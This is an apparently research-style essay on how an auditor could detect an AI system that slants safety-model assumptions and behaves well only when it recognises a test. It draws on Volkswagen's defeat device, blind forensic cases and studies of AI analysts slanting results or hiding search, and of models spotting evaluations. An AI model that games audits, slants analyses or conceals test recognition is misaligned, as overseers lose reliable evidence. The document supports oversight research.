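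In the version of their paper that the European Central Bank published, Behn and colleagues found that the default estimates banks used for regulation were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual default rates. Estimates with no effect on capital did not have the same downward bias. Greater care over the estimates that determined capital would not explain the difference, because it should have made them more accurate, and they were less accurate. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they understated, which suggests that they knew about the risk. If supervisors had used actual default rates instead, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%.

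Banks' estimates understated defaults by more on loans made in the year after the reform than on loans made the year before. The difference was about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and about 1 point in 2010. The understatement was also larger under a version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the inputs themselves. Banks do not seem to have lowered their estimates for existing loans, which did not change significantly when those loans moved to the new rules. Behn and colleagues think the most natural interpretation is that banks exploited their discretion, though they accept that others are possible.

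An auditor should therefore not expect to find altered figures behind a slant. Supervisors had examined and approved the German models before the banks used them for regulation, and the researchers found the slant by comparing estimates of the same risk made under different stakes. They used the banks' ordinary reports and planted no loans.

### Fake cases in a Houston crime laboratory

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which mainly serves the city's police, has hidden fake cases among its analysts' real work since 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the programme works. A quality division that is separate from the laboratory sections prepares the cases, so it knows the right answers. A fake drink-driving case, for instance, contains blood with a known alcohol concentration in the same kit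 that police officers use. The quality staff take the suspect's name from a website that generates fake names, invent a driving licence number, pick a Houston address from an online map and get a genuine case number from the police system. Several officers let the staff submit requests in their names, and the staff tell the officer when they do, so that he doesn't reveal the test if an analyst calls with a question.

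By 2018 the laboratory was aiming for fake cases to make up about 5% of each section's work. Analysts completed 901 of them between September 2015 and December 2018. In 40 of these, firearms examiners knew they were taking part in a blind check of a colleague's conclusions. Analysts spotted 51 of the other 861 as fake.

| Section | Fake cases completed | Spotted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
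| Toxicology | 381 | 13 | 3.4% |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 | 10.9% |
| Fingerprint comparison | 107 | 1 | 0.9% |
| Fingerprint processing | 34 | 3 | 8.8% |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 | 12.0% |
| Forensic biology | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| Digital, audio and video | 14 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 861 | 51 | 5.9% |

Most of the clues had nothing to do with the science. Some forms were too neat for a police officer to have filled them in. Several blood kits had consecutive case numbers and arrived in the same batch. Two analysts who worked near each other received portions of the same drug sample and noticed that their spectra were almost identical. A crowbar had fingerprints in places where nobody would normally hold one. One evidence record showed that the quality division had previously had the item. One firearms examiner correctly decided that a case was fake because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had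 never examined that gun before.

The laboratory used these discoveries to improve the disguise. An analyst who correctly reports a fake gets a Starbucks gift card, and one who reports a real case as fake pays a dollar. Either way, the analyst has to give reasons. The quality staff learned from this to write messily, sometimes with the wrong hand, and to use guns and drugs that the police were about to destroy instead of guns from the laboratory's own collection or pure drug standards from a supplier. However, the reward also made analysts more alert to the programme.

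The 5.9% figure counts only the cases that analysts reported, so it leaves out any they suspected but didn't mention. This probably matters little in Houston, where analysts had a small reward for speaking up and no obvious reason to keep quiet. It would matter a great deal with an AI author that wanted to behave well only in tests, because reporting its suspicions would help the auditor disguise the next test.

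There is some evidence that disguising tests is worthwhile. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 exercise in which laboratories received some samples they knew were tests and others that looked like routine work. Missed detections and false detections were both more common in the disguised samples. In Houston, by contrast, analysts completed every fake case satisfactorily. The unexpected results came from mistakes in preparing the samples, such as methamphetamine contaminating a cocaine sample. The fake cases did reveal two weak procedures, including one that let staff overlook a ticked box requesting a fingerprint examination. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme like theirs needs at least two people working on it full time.

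"Satisfactory" is a generous standard in cases that call for judgement. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 51 fake cases from 2015 to 2021, in which examiners decided whether bullets and cartridge cases had come from the same gun. The examiners never declared a false match or a false non-match. But they called the evidence inconclusive in 40.3% of the comparisons, including 31% of the true matches and 74% of the true non-matches. The laboratory doesn't count an inconclusive answer as an error if the reasoning is sound.

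Neuman and colleagues have a good explanation, which is that ruling a gun out takes more proof than matching it and the staff had deliberately made many cases difficult. However, an examiner who favoured the police would also have a reason to write "inconclusive" when the evidence pointed away from a suspect's gun. Nothing in the results suggests that Houston's examiners do this, but the programme could not have detected it if they did, because it does not vary which side a given answer helps. Hidden samples with known answers are good for finding errors, but to find a slant among defensible answers, the laboratory would need pairs of cases in which the same evidence helps the police in one and hurts them in the other.

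### A false signal in a gravitational-wave detector

Houston's analysts knew that some of their cases might be fake, but they usually didn't recognize the fakes. Physicists had used a similar policy in a search where a false alarm would have been extremely embarrassing. LIGO, in the United States, and Virgo, in Italy, look for gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space from events such as the merger of two black holes. In 2010 nobody had yet detected one.

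The scientists routinely tested the detectors by moving the mirrors as a passing wave would. They marked most of these artificial signals in the data. According to *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run* (2010), the collaborations also agreed to a "blind injection challenge", in which a small number of artificial signals would be unmarked. The analysts knew about the challenge, but not when the signals would come, what they would look like or how many there would be. Because there might be none at all, an analyst who had found no fake so far could not assume that the next promising signal was one.

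The first attempt went partly wrong. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010) reports that one artificial signal arrived while the ground at Livingston was shaking. The analysts' quality rules excluded that stretch of data, and the signal with it, from their main list of events. They had planned to search the excluded data too, but the organisers revealed the details of the artificial signals first. The collaborations therefore lost the chance to see how the analysts would handle a surprising candidate in poor data.

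The next attempt worked. On 16 September 2010, the search found what looked like a merger in both LIGO detectors. To estimate how often noise could produce such a match, the analysts shifted the data from one detector in time relative to the other. A real wave reaches both detectors almost together, so any match in the shifted data is a coincidence. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (2011) reports that the candidate was louder than every such coincidence in its mass range during the whole run. Virgo showed no clear signal, but this was no reason for doubt because it was only about a quarter as sensitive. The organisers revealed that the signal was artificial only after the analysts had finished. The collaborations considered the challenge a success because the analysts had found the signal and judged it very likely to be a gravitational wave.

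*Parameter estimation for compact binary coalescence signals* (2013) lists several flaws in the fake signal. The signal had the wrong sign in the two LIGO detectors, which made it inconsistent with the signal in Virgo. A software bug had set part of the waveform to zero. The organisers had also used an unusual approximation to calculate the waveform, which gave the analysts significantly wrong values for the masses of the two objects. A flawed fake can evidently still test how people handle a candidate signal, but someone looking for fakes with an accurate model of real signals might have used these flaws to identify it.

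*GW070605* (2026) describes an artificial signal in old LIGO data that was missing from the public list of such signals. When researchers ran a modern search program on the data, they found the signal, which seemed to be a merger of two neutron stars that everyone had missed. The program estimated that noise would produce something so convincing less than once in a billion years. If the auditor of an AI author loses track of one audit task, a world model about an invented plant could likewise end up in a real safety case. She needs a complete and secret register of every task she has planted.

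LIGO and Virgo show that people can know about a policy of hidden tests without being able to identify the tests, but not that the policy restrains anyone who wants to cheat. *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the second joint LIGO-Virgo run* (2012) describes the tests as a check on the analysis software and the procedures for validating events. The analysts shared the organisers' aim of recognising a real wave and not announcing a false one, so they had good reason to treat each candidate as possibly real. An author with a slant would gain by treating tests and real tasks differently, and so would want to tell them apart.

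### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen had a motive to treat emissions tests differently from normal driving, and it could recognise the tests. American regulators tested new cars in a laboratory, running them on rollers through a fixed, published driving pattern. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen installed software in certain diesel cars that detected the test and turned the emissions controls fully on only during it. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard.

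Tests run for another purpose exposed this cheat. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to test American diesel cars to show European lawmakers that low emissions were feasible, according to the timeline of CAFEE (2019), West Virginia University's centre for engines and emissions. Between March and May 2013, the university's engineers tested three cars on the road and in the laboratory. Fortune (2015) reports that they fitted portable equipment to two Volkswagens and a BMW for a run from San Diego to Seattle, and that the disappointing results came from the Volkswagens. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the nitrogen oxides that the standard allowed, and the other 5 to 20 times. Similar cars passed the official test in the California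 regulator's laboratory, according to Fortune.

The worse of the two cars therefore emitted at least fifteen times as much on the road as in the laboratory. More laboratory tests would not have revealed this, because the car would have passed every time and the regulators would have become more confident in the wrong conclusion. An audit fails in the same way if the author recognises all its tasks, however often the auditor repeats or reverses them.

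The gap alone did not prove cheating, because a high reading on the road can have innocent causes, such as hills, cold weather or a faulty part. The engineers submitted their report in May 2014. According to CAFEE's timeline, Volkswagen's engineers did not admit to the defeat device until 3 September 2015, more than 15 months later. An auditor who finds that an AI author's choices differ between two sets of tasks should also expect to spend time checking for innocent explanations.

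Europe later added on-road emissions tests. ICCT (2025) says that most diesel vehicles from before 2018, when this testing took effect, still emit a lot of nitrogen oxides. It estimates that 16 million vehicles with suspicious emissions, from all manufacturers, remain in use in Europe and the United Kingdom. The ICCT says only that these emissions are consistent with a likely defeat device, so the evidence is weaker than it was against Volkswagen. Still, if the estimate is even roughly right, the problem with recognisable tests extended far beyond Volkswagen.

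### What changes when the author is an AI system

An analyst in Houston has many cases to get through, only about one in twenty of them fake, and she notices a clue such as neat handwriting only by chance. An AI author could look for similar clues in every task. It could compare the names, dates, addresses and reference numbers with one another, and check whether the evidence is cleaner than usual. The rate at which an AI author recognises audit tasks could therefore be much higher than 5.9%.

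People also find it hard to keep up two standards of conduct for years. They get tired, forget which cases they suspected, or tell a colleague what they are doing. Software has none of these weaknesses. Volkswagen's software ran in nearly half a million cars that the company had to recall, and it did not depend on drivers or mechanics keeping a secret.

Recognition is more damaging when the auditor tests many copies of one AI author. A badly disguised sample in Houston usually goes to one analyst, and a colleague might have missed the flaw. Copies of an AI author have the same knowledge and habits, so a flaw that reveals the test to one copy will probably reveal it to most of the others. If the auditor gives that task to four copies, all four may work carefully because they know they are being audited.

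The auditor also knows less about its subject's motives than these researchers did. Murrie and colleagues assigned each expert to a side, and the economists could tell from a bank's accounts how much it needed capital. An AI author has no employer or balance sheet that would show which outcome it prefers.

In other respects an AI author is easier to audit than a person. Murrie and colleagues could show that the experts were biased as a group but not which of them were. The copies in an audit are all the same author, so a difference between the two groups of copies can be attributed to that author. Copies that cannot see each other's work cannot compare their tasks, whereas the Houston laboratory had to give similar drug samples to analysts who sat apart. The auditor can also repeat the deception. Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that the experts in his experiment would probably never believe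 the researchers again, even in an honest study. A new copy of an AI author has no memory of the last audit, so the auditor can reuse the same invented plant, provided that no account of it has reached the author's notes or training data.

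## Do AI analysts slant their modelling choices?

Experts and banks slanted their estimates when they had a reason to. Researchers have run related experiments on AI agents (here, LLMs that write code, run it and decide what to try next). These agents analysed data and did not write world models, but both jobs require choosing among defensible variables, equations and samples, and those choices can decide the answer.

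### Opposite beliefs about the same data

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents four questions on which human researchers disagree: how immigration changes public support for the welfare state, how coffee affects health, how social media affects teenagers' mental health, and how the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question, they assigned each of two opposing beliefs to 20 agents. In the immigration experiment, half the agents read that they were scientists who wanted much tougher immigration laws and thought immigration undermined support for welfare. The other half read the reverse. Miao and colleagues also told every agent to analyse the data rigorously, and didn't ask any agent for a particular result.

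Each agent worked in ten rounds. In each round it fitted ten statistical models, looked at the results and decided what to change. After the last round it picked one of its 100 models as its main finding.

The agents' findings tended to match the beliefs they had been given. On immigration, the agents estimated how much support for welfare changes when the immigrant share of the population rises by one percentage point. The two groups' average estimates differed by 0.020, or two percentage points. Among human research teams that had earlier analysed the same surveys, the gap between those for and against immigration was 0.028, so the agents reproduced 72% of the human gap. The agents' gap remained when the researchers replaced Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with OpenAI's Codex, and when they fixed in advance which quantity the agents had to estimate.

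Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which removed any real link between immigration and attitudes to welfare. The gap shrank to 0.008 but did not disappear, so the agents could find some support for either belief in data that contained no effect. The smaller gap suggests that real patterns in the original data had given the agents more to choose from.

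Reviewers would have had trouble spotting the problem. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, reviewed all 160 main findings and passed 137 of them (86%) as free of any error serious enough to discredit the estimate. It passed findings on the two sides of each question at similar rates. People with doctoral-level training in statistics reviewed 40 of the findings, with three reviewers per finding, and a majority passed 31 (78%). These rates are somewhat inflated, because another agent had already repaired weak statistical inference in the final scripts, and the reviewers read a structured summary instead of the code. The reviewers also had instructions to pass any analysis that a competent researcher could defend, even if they would have chosen differently. But a reviewer has to judge c, the share of sensor failures that affect both sensors at once, by much the same standard, accepting any value that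 a competent researcher could defend.

The agents logged every model they fitted, so the researchers could see where the gap between the two groups came from. In the first round, the groups got nearly identical results on all four questions. The gap grew over the following rounds as the groups tried different kinds of model, and it grew again when each agent picked its main finding.

In two of the logs, for example, an anti-immigration agent and a pro-immigration agent each ran a simple regression and found that support for welfare was slightly lower where immigration was higher. The anti-immigration agent treated this as evidence for its view. The pro-immigration agent suspected that other differences between countries were responsible, and decided to compare each country with itself over time. Either response is defensible, but an agent that makes the extra check only after a result that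 goes against its view will end up with a slanted set of models.

The most important choice was how to measure immigration. Models using the number of immigrants already living in a country mostly gave negative effects, while those using recent arrivals mostly gave positive ones. The odds of using recent arrivals were about twice as high for a pro-immigration agent as for an anti-immigration agent. A reader of a single report could not have known that the agent had tried both measures.

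### Measuring how unusual a result is

When thousands of analyses are defensible, it helps to know where the reported one falls among them. Miao and colleagues propose a number for this, the m-value, which they model on the familiar p-value. To get a p-value, a statistician keeps the analysis fixed and works out how often new data would give a result at least this extreme if there were no effect. For an m-value, she keeps the data fixed and varies the analysis:

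m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one) and (share with a result at or above it)

The doubling allows for extreme results in either direction, as in a two-sided test. If 1.5% of defensible analyses give a result at or below the reported one, m is 0.03.

Nobody can list every defensible analysis, so the researchers estimate the m-value by running agents many times, a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap. For the immigration question, they used 20 agents with each of the two beliefs and 20 with no stated belief. These agents logged about 6,000 models, of which 4,392 passed review and had usable results. To find the m-value of any reported result, the researchers count how many of the 4,392 models gave a result at least as extreme in the same direction. The whole set cost about $100.

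The set shows how much an analyst's choices can change the result. About 71% of the models gave a negative effect, but the middle 95% ranged from a strongly significant negative effect to a significant positive one. Measured in effect size, this range was 2.8 times as wide as the average 95% confidence interval of a single model. Even a correctly calculated error bar in one report would therefore have left out most of the uncertainty.

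The researchers compared 897 analyses by human teams with this set. They found that 13.5% of the human analyses had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected from analyses drawn at random from the set. The excess was much larger among statistically significant results, and the researchers consider it consistent with selective reporting. It may also arise because people and agents work differently. About a fifth of the human analyses used a type of model that no agent had used, and an unusual method can give an unusual result without any selection.

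An m-value also depends on which agents produce the comparison runs. Two thirds of the runs came from agents with an assigned belief, which probably widened the range and made slanted reports look more ordinary. If an auditor built the comparison from copies of a slanted author, all with the same stake, the slant would look typical.

Even with a fair comparison, the auditor would learn little about the sensor example from one m-value. Suppose honest copies choose values of c around 3% and vary as much as the earlier sample-size calculation assumed. About 37% of them would write 2.5% or less, so a slanted author that writes 2.5% gets an m-value of about 0.75. Even if it slants ten independent numbers by a similar amount, the m-value of its final estimate only falls to about 0.26. To detect a slant of this size, the auditor has to average over many tasks, as she does with reversed pairs.

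### An experiment in which belief made no difference

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, studied the same immigration question with data from the same international survey. They ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each with no stated belief, and 20 times each after telling the agent in the prompt that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies.

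The stated belief had no detectable effect on the estimates. Both agents' average effect was −0.008 standard deviations without it and −0.007 with it. Claude Code concluded that the evidence supported the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs without the belief and 5 of 20 with it. Codex did so in 3 runs without it and 4 with it. Chance could easily produce differences of this size, but 20 runs are too few to rule out a real rise from 10% to 25%, which would matter.

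Alizadeh and colleagues report that the belief changed the agents' methods. Claude Code, for instance, included more countries, and Codex more often controlled for fixed differences between countries and years. But none of the changes in individual choices was statistically detectable, and the changes in one agent were unrelated to those in the other, so the belief may not have affected their methods.

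A direct request had a much larger effect on one of the agents. In a third set of runs, the agents were asked to try defensible alternatives and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code found support for the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2, while Codex rose only from 3 to 5. Claude Code's estimates had hardly changed, so it was drawing a different conclusion from similar numbers.

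The researchers attribute this mainly to missing decision rules. Without the request, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans defined in advance what would count as support, and with it only 8 did. Missing rules can't be the whole explanation, because at least six of the eight runs that still had a rule also found support. In a guaranteed-safe system, a verifier would compute the verdict from the world model and a specification fixed beforehand, so an author couldn't slant the verdict by leaving the decision rule open. An author could still slant a written summary or recommendation this way.

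### Why the experiments disagree

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, tested both stated beliefs and direct requests on a larger scale. They ran 4,946 analyses with four LLMs and three datasets, and specified in advance the quantity each analysis had to estimate. Some prompts were neutral, some told the agent that the hypothesis was probably false, and some told it to expect confirmation. Two others told it to search for the most favourable defensible analysis, and the stronger of these also told it to succeed by whatever means and not to mention this in the report.

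Prompting the AI analysts to be sceptical or enthusiastic made only a modest difference. But the strongest search instruction raised the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis by 34 to 66 percentage points over the sceptical prompt, depending on the dataset. An AI auditor that read the full record of each run rejected 57% of runs with the strongest instruction, compared with 21% to 23% of runs with neutral, sceptical or enthusiastic prompts. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the differences between prompts but did not remove them.

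| | Miao and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues | Bertran and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beliefs compared | Two opposites | One belief and none | Sceptical, neutral and enthusiastic |
| Reminders of the belief | Every round | None | None |
| When agents chose their methods | Before and after seeing results | In a plan written before any analysis | At any time |
| Estimate that counted | One chosen from 100 | Average of all models in a run | One main estimate |
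| Effect of belief alone | Large | None detected | Modest |

Timing probably explains part of the disagreement. In Miao and colleagues' experiment, the groups barely differed in the first round, before the agents had seen any results. Alizadeh and colleagues' agents had to write their whole plan before seeing any results and then follow it, so the two findings are compatible. Averaging all the models in a run also removes any slant that comes from picking a favourite, but this can't explain the whole disagreement, because Miao and colleagues found a gap by the tenth round even in that average.

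Belief alone had only a modest effect on Bertran and colleagues' agents, even though they could look at results before settling on a method and reported a single main estimate. The reminders in Miao and colleagues' immigration experiment may well explain the larger effect there. Miao and colleagues told each agent to recall its perspective at the start of every round and to trust its own judgement about which findings were credible. After ten reminders, an agent may treat a belief almost as an instruction. Rerunning the experiment without the reminders would take 40 agents and, at the reported $1.68 per agent, cost less than $70.

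Other differences may have contributed. Alizadeh and colleagues told their agents that an earlier study had found no general effect, which may have made the agents cautious. They also required the agents to include all six survey questions about welfare, and they used newer models. None of the three teams varied all these features one at a time, so the explanation remains uncertain.

Writing a plan in advance would probably give less protection in the sensor example. The immigration agents had to run models to learn which choices favoured their side. An agent writing a safety model can see from the formula that a low c makes the danger look smaller, so it could slant c in the plan itself.

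### The variation an audit would face

AI agents' analyses vary a lot even when nobody gives the agents a belief. In Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment, Claude Code fitted from 14 to 107 models per run with identical instructions. In Bertran and colleagues' analyses of American election surveys, every agent estimated the same quantity, but the acceptable estimates ranged from negative to positive.

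An auditor could try to record the author's other choices and adjust for them. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) gives some idea of how much this would help. It used LLMs to map the choices made in 223 analyses of whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Human teams produced 19 of these, and the other 204 came from Bertran and colleagues' set of AI analyses, all produced by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The analyses diverged at 317 points, but only 17 of these were both common and seriously contested.

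Balaji and colleagues then tried to predict the AI agents' results from their choices at 36 of these points. In analyses not used to fit the prediction, the choices accounted for about 29% of the variation in verdicts and 8% of the variation in effect size. Adjusting for such choices would therefore leave most of the noise in place, though it might help more where authors have more freedom. In the immigration experiment, where agents could choose among several outcomes and measures, Miao and colleagues predicted quite accurately from an agent's choices whether its estimate would be positive or negative.

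The auditor also shouldn't rely on the author's account of its choices. Balaji and colleagues found that 7% to 9% of the decisions in the code did not appear in the written report. This figure is rough, because it about doubled in one comparison when a different LLM did the reading. For a disputed number like c, the auditor can instead take the value directly from the world model's code.

An auditor could reduce the noise by leaving the author less to decide. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents one human team's documented method and let them depart from it where they saw good reason, the agents' estimates clustered around the team's own. The auditor could similarly supply most of the world model and ask only for the disputed assumptions. She would need fewer pairs, but she would learn less about what the author does when it has more freedom, and the task might no longer resemble the author's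 usual work.

Auditors would also learn little about one model by auditing another. When Alizadeh and colleagues asked for supportive results, Claude Code became less likely to control for fixed differences between countries and years, while Codex became more likely to. Across nearly 200 recorded choices, the two agents' responses to this request were unrelated. Bertran and colleagues found that different LLMs given the same prompt could have quite different rates of support. An auditor should therefore repeat at least part of the audit whenever a new AI model takes over writing the world model.

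Agents from different companies can make similar modelling choices. In Alizadeh and colleagues' comparison, the statistical models of Claude Code and Codex resembled each other more than either resembled those of the human teams. Neither agent included Hungary, Latvia, Slovenia, Poland, Croatia or Russia, all of which appeared in some of the human analyses. Miao and colleagues report that m-values based on Codex agree closely with those based on Claude Code. This agreement is good evidence that the method gives repeatable results, but it can't show whether both agents overlook the same analyses.

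### Slants that nobody asked for

All these experiments gave agents a belief or a goal. They show that slanted analyses are possible and hard to detect, but not that AI authors have slants of their own. An agent told it is a scientist with strong views on immigration may be playing the role it was given.

An auditor can still use the persona prompts to plant a slant in some copies and check that her reversed pairs can detect it, but Alizadeh and colleagues' result shows that the planting may fail. If she tells copies that they believe in the AI controller and the pairs show no difference, the pairs may be too weak, or the copies may have ignored the belief. A direct instruction to favour the controller would be a better first test. Codex barely responded even to that kind of request, so she should also check, for instance in the copies' working notes, that they tried to follow it.

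There is some evidence that AI systems show preferences nobody requested, mostly from tasks simpler than modelling. Trabelsi and colleagues found that the LLMs they tested overestimated the salaries of AI jobs. Bo and colleagues found that the models they tested tended to bet on an algorithm even when its record was worse than that of human experts. However, the UK AI Security Institute found no research sabotage in the models it tested. None of these results shows whether an author would choose a lower c for an AI controller.

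An AI auditor might also favour its own model's work, but Bertran and colleagues' figures show how hard this is to identify. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both their auditor and one of their four analysts. With the neutral prompt, it rejected 5% of the analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 19% to 29% of those by each of the other models. This might be favouritism, or Claude Sonnet 4.5 might have done better work. The auditor was not always lenient towards its own model, since with the strongest search instruction it rejected 48% of that model's analyses but only 32% of those by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model. To find out which explanation is right, someone would have to give the same analyses to an auditor from another company. Miao and colleagues avoided the problem by having an OpenAI model review an Anthropic model's work.

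One of Bertran and colleagues' datasets would suit a direct test of whether AI analysts favour AI. It comes from a randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the agents had to judge whether AI assistance makes programmers slower. Bertran and colleagues did not look for a pro-AI slant, but they could do so by giving half the agents the same data with the group labels swapped, so that times recorded with AI appear as times without it. An even-handed analyst would make the same choices in both versions, and only the direction of the estimated effect would change. An analyst that favoured AI would tend to choose methods that shrink the apparent slowdown in one version and enlarge the apparent speed-up in the other. A convincing test would need many such datasets, because this one provides only one reversed pair, however many agents analyse it.

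## Can capable models tell an audit task from a real one?

A reversed pair shows how an author normally behaves only if the author treats it as normal work. Recent models do much better than guessing when researchers show them a conversation and ask whether it was a test or real use. But when the UK AI Security Institute asked models to tell real coding sessions from simulations of the same tasks, most did no better than guessing. Whether an author can spot an audit task therefore depends largely on how closely the task resembles its real ones.

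### Three meanings of evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness usually means a model's ability to recognise a test. Researchers also use the term when a model mentions a test unprompted, or when it behaves differently because it thinks it is being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) argues for distinguishing these three meanings, and each needs its own measure.

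Researchers measure a model's ability to recognize tests by showing it the record of a task and asking whether the task came from a test. They also give the model tasks and look for unprompted mentions of testing in its answers and any written reasoning they can see.

Researchers can't directly observe a model's belief about whether a task is an audit, so it is harder to measure whether the model acts on that belief. OpenAI relies on the model's written reasoning. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines "metagaming" as reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored, and "oversight gaming" as also seeming to act on that reasoning in a way that makes the test result misleading. Another model reads the reasoning and applies the labels, and OpenAI accepts that this can't establish cause. The short review in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) suggests that evidence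 is mixed on how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour.

A model that mentions a test may still do the task as if it were real, and it may be wrong about being tested. OpenAI's card refers to security incidents in which other companies' models incorrectly stated that parts of their environment were simulated, and then acted outside the limits of their task. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared 37 open models and found that most measures of evaluation awareness were only weakly related, so a high score on one doesn't imply a high score on another.

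A model that never mentions a test may still have recognised it. Some researchers look for this by reading a model's internal activity while it works. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the system card (testing report) that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, reports such results by turn. In 6.8% of turns, the internal activity suggested that the model suspected a test, but the model said so in fewer than one in twenty of those turns. In another 0.8% of turns, the model mentioned a test although the internal reading had found no sign of suspicion, so neither reading the internal activity nor checking what the model says catches every case.

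Researchers can build a model that recognises tests without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes one designed to print a section sign when it recognises a test and never to mention the test in words. A reader who didn't know what the sign meant couldn't tell from the output that the model had recognised the test.

When a model's written reasoning doesn't mention being tested, that is also becoming weaker evidence that the model hasn't recognized the test. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra controls its written reasoning better than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to write down incriminating information. OpenAI has also warned that metagaming may not stay legible in a model's reasoning as training continues.

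### What models can tell when asked

In 2025, Needham, Edkins and colleagues were the first to measure systematically how well models can tell tests from real conversations, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The usual score is the AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The best of their nine models scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of AI agents. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), the best model still did worse than a simple human baseline.

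*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models and a new collection of 746 transcripts. Of these, 413 came from tests and 333 from real use, mostly chats and coding sessions that people had made public. Twelve models acted as judges, each answering up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether someone was likely to use the output or only score it. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. Li and colleagues chose the questions separately for each judge because a fixed set that suited one model had understated the ability of others by up to 0.08.

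| Judges | AUROC, from oldest to newest model |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 0.76, 0.88, 0.89 |
| OpenAI | 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 |
| Google | 0.76, 0.87 |
| Four open models | between 0.78 and 0.81 |

The newest model scored highest in each of the three closed families. Size may partly explain this for Anthropic, because its lowest-scoring model, Claude Haiku 4.5, is small and its highest-scoring model, Claude Opus 4.6, is large.

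A model with an AUROC of 0.89 still fails to recognise many tests. If the scores of tests and of real conversations follow bell curves of equal width, a model that wrongly flags 5% of real conversations catches about 54% of the tests. With an AUROC of 0.76, it catches about 26%.

These scores probably overstate how well the same models would recognise a disguised audit. Many of the tests were standard benchmarks that nobody had tried to disguise. Chats were also more common among the tests, and agent sessions among the real conversations, so a crude rule that called every chat a test and every agent session real would score about 0.60 on this collection. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* similarly found that open models' skill at spotting tests was mostly sensitivity to benchmark format.

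Li and colleagues also found a bias in how researchers collect the real conversations. They had six models each produce transcripts from real coding conversations, and had all six judge the results. On a scale from 0 (real use) to 1 (test), the judges' scores averaged 0.41 for transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5, 0.53 for those by GPT models and 0.60 for those by Gemini models. Every judge found the Claude transcripts the most realistic, including the judges from other companies. The model that wrote the transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variance in scores, when it should have accounted for none. Every judge will therefore look better at recognising tests if most of the real conversations come from Claude than if they come from Gemini.

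Li and colleagues tried to remove the bias by having the judge rewrite the last few messages of each conversation, but the bias was about as large even after the judge had rewritten nine messages. It came mainly from writing style and much less from what users had asked for. If an auditor uses an LLM to write the documents for her audit tasks, while engineers or a different LLM write the documents for real tasks, the AI being audited might tell the two apart by style alone. However, the study looked at the models' side of the conversation and not at the documents they received.

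Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit on how well models recognise tests unprompted, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so without being asked. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which neither Li and colleagues nor earlier researchers have tested. An auditor can't safely assume honesty from a model that may behave well only in tests.

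### The same tasks, real and simulated

When the tests and the real conversations contain different tasks, a high AUROC doesn't reveal what gave the tests away. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, distinguish two sources of suspicion. One is the task, for instance when a model faces a high-stakes decision that nobody would normally hand to it. The other is the environment, for instance when a simulated user behaves oddly or a simulated tool returns output that looks fake. (Souly and Kirk also supervised the work on *EvalDetectBench*, so the two studies are not fully independent.)

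To test the environment alone, the researchers began with real Claude Code sessions from the institute's staff. An LLM summarised the task in each session, and the researchers reran the tasks in a simulation, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing the user and inventing the tools' output. Petri, an existing open-source simulator, often produced unrealistic sessions, so the researchers intercepted Claude Code's requests and copied its tools and its way of managing long sessions. Sonnet 4.5 then compared the two simulators on the same kind of task and rated the improved one less test-like 74% of the time.

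The researchers then showed a model one real session and one simulated session, in random order, and asked which was more likely to be the test. Most models were right less than half the time. The best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. When the researchers asked about single sessions instead, the models labeled real and simulated sessions as tests at similar rates.

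This is encouraging for an auditor, but the evidence is narrow. It covers only three Anthropic models from 2025, because GPT-5 took part only in other parts of the study. The real sessions all came from Sonnet 4.5, while each judge had produced the simulated sessions it judged. Opus 4.5 may therefore have noticed a difference between two models' styles rather than a flaw in the simulation. The real sessions also came from an organisation whose main work is testing AI systems, so they may have looked more like tests than ordinary coding does.

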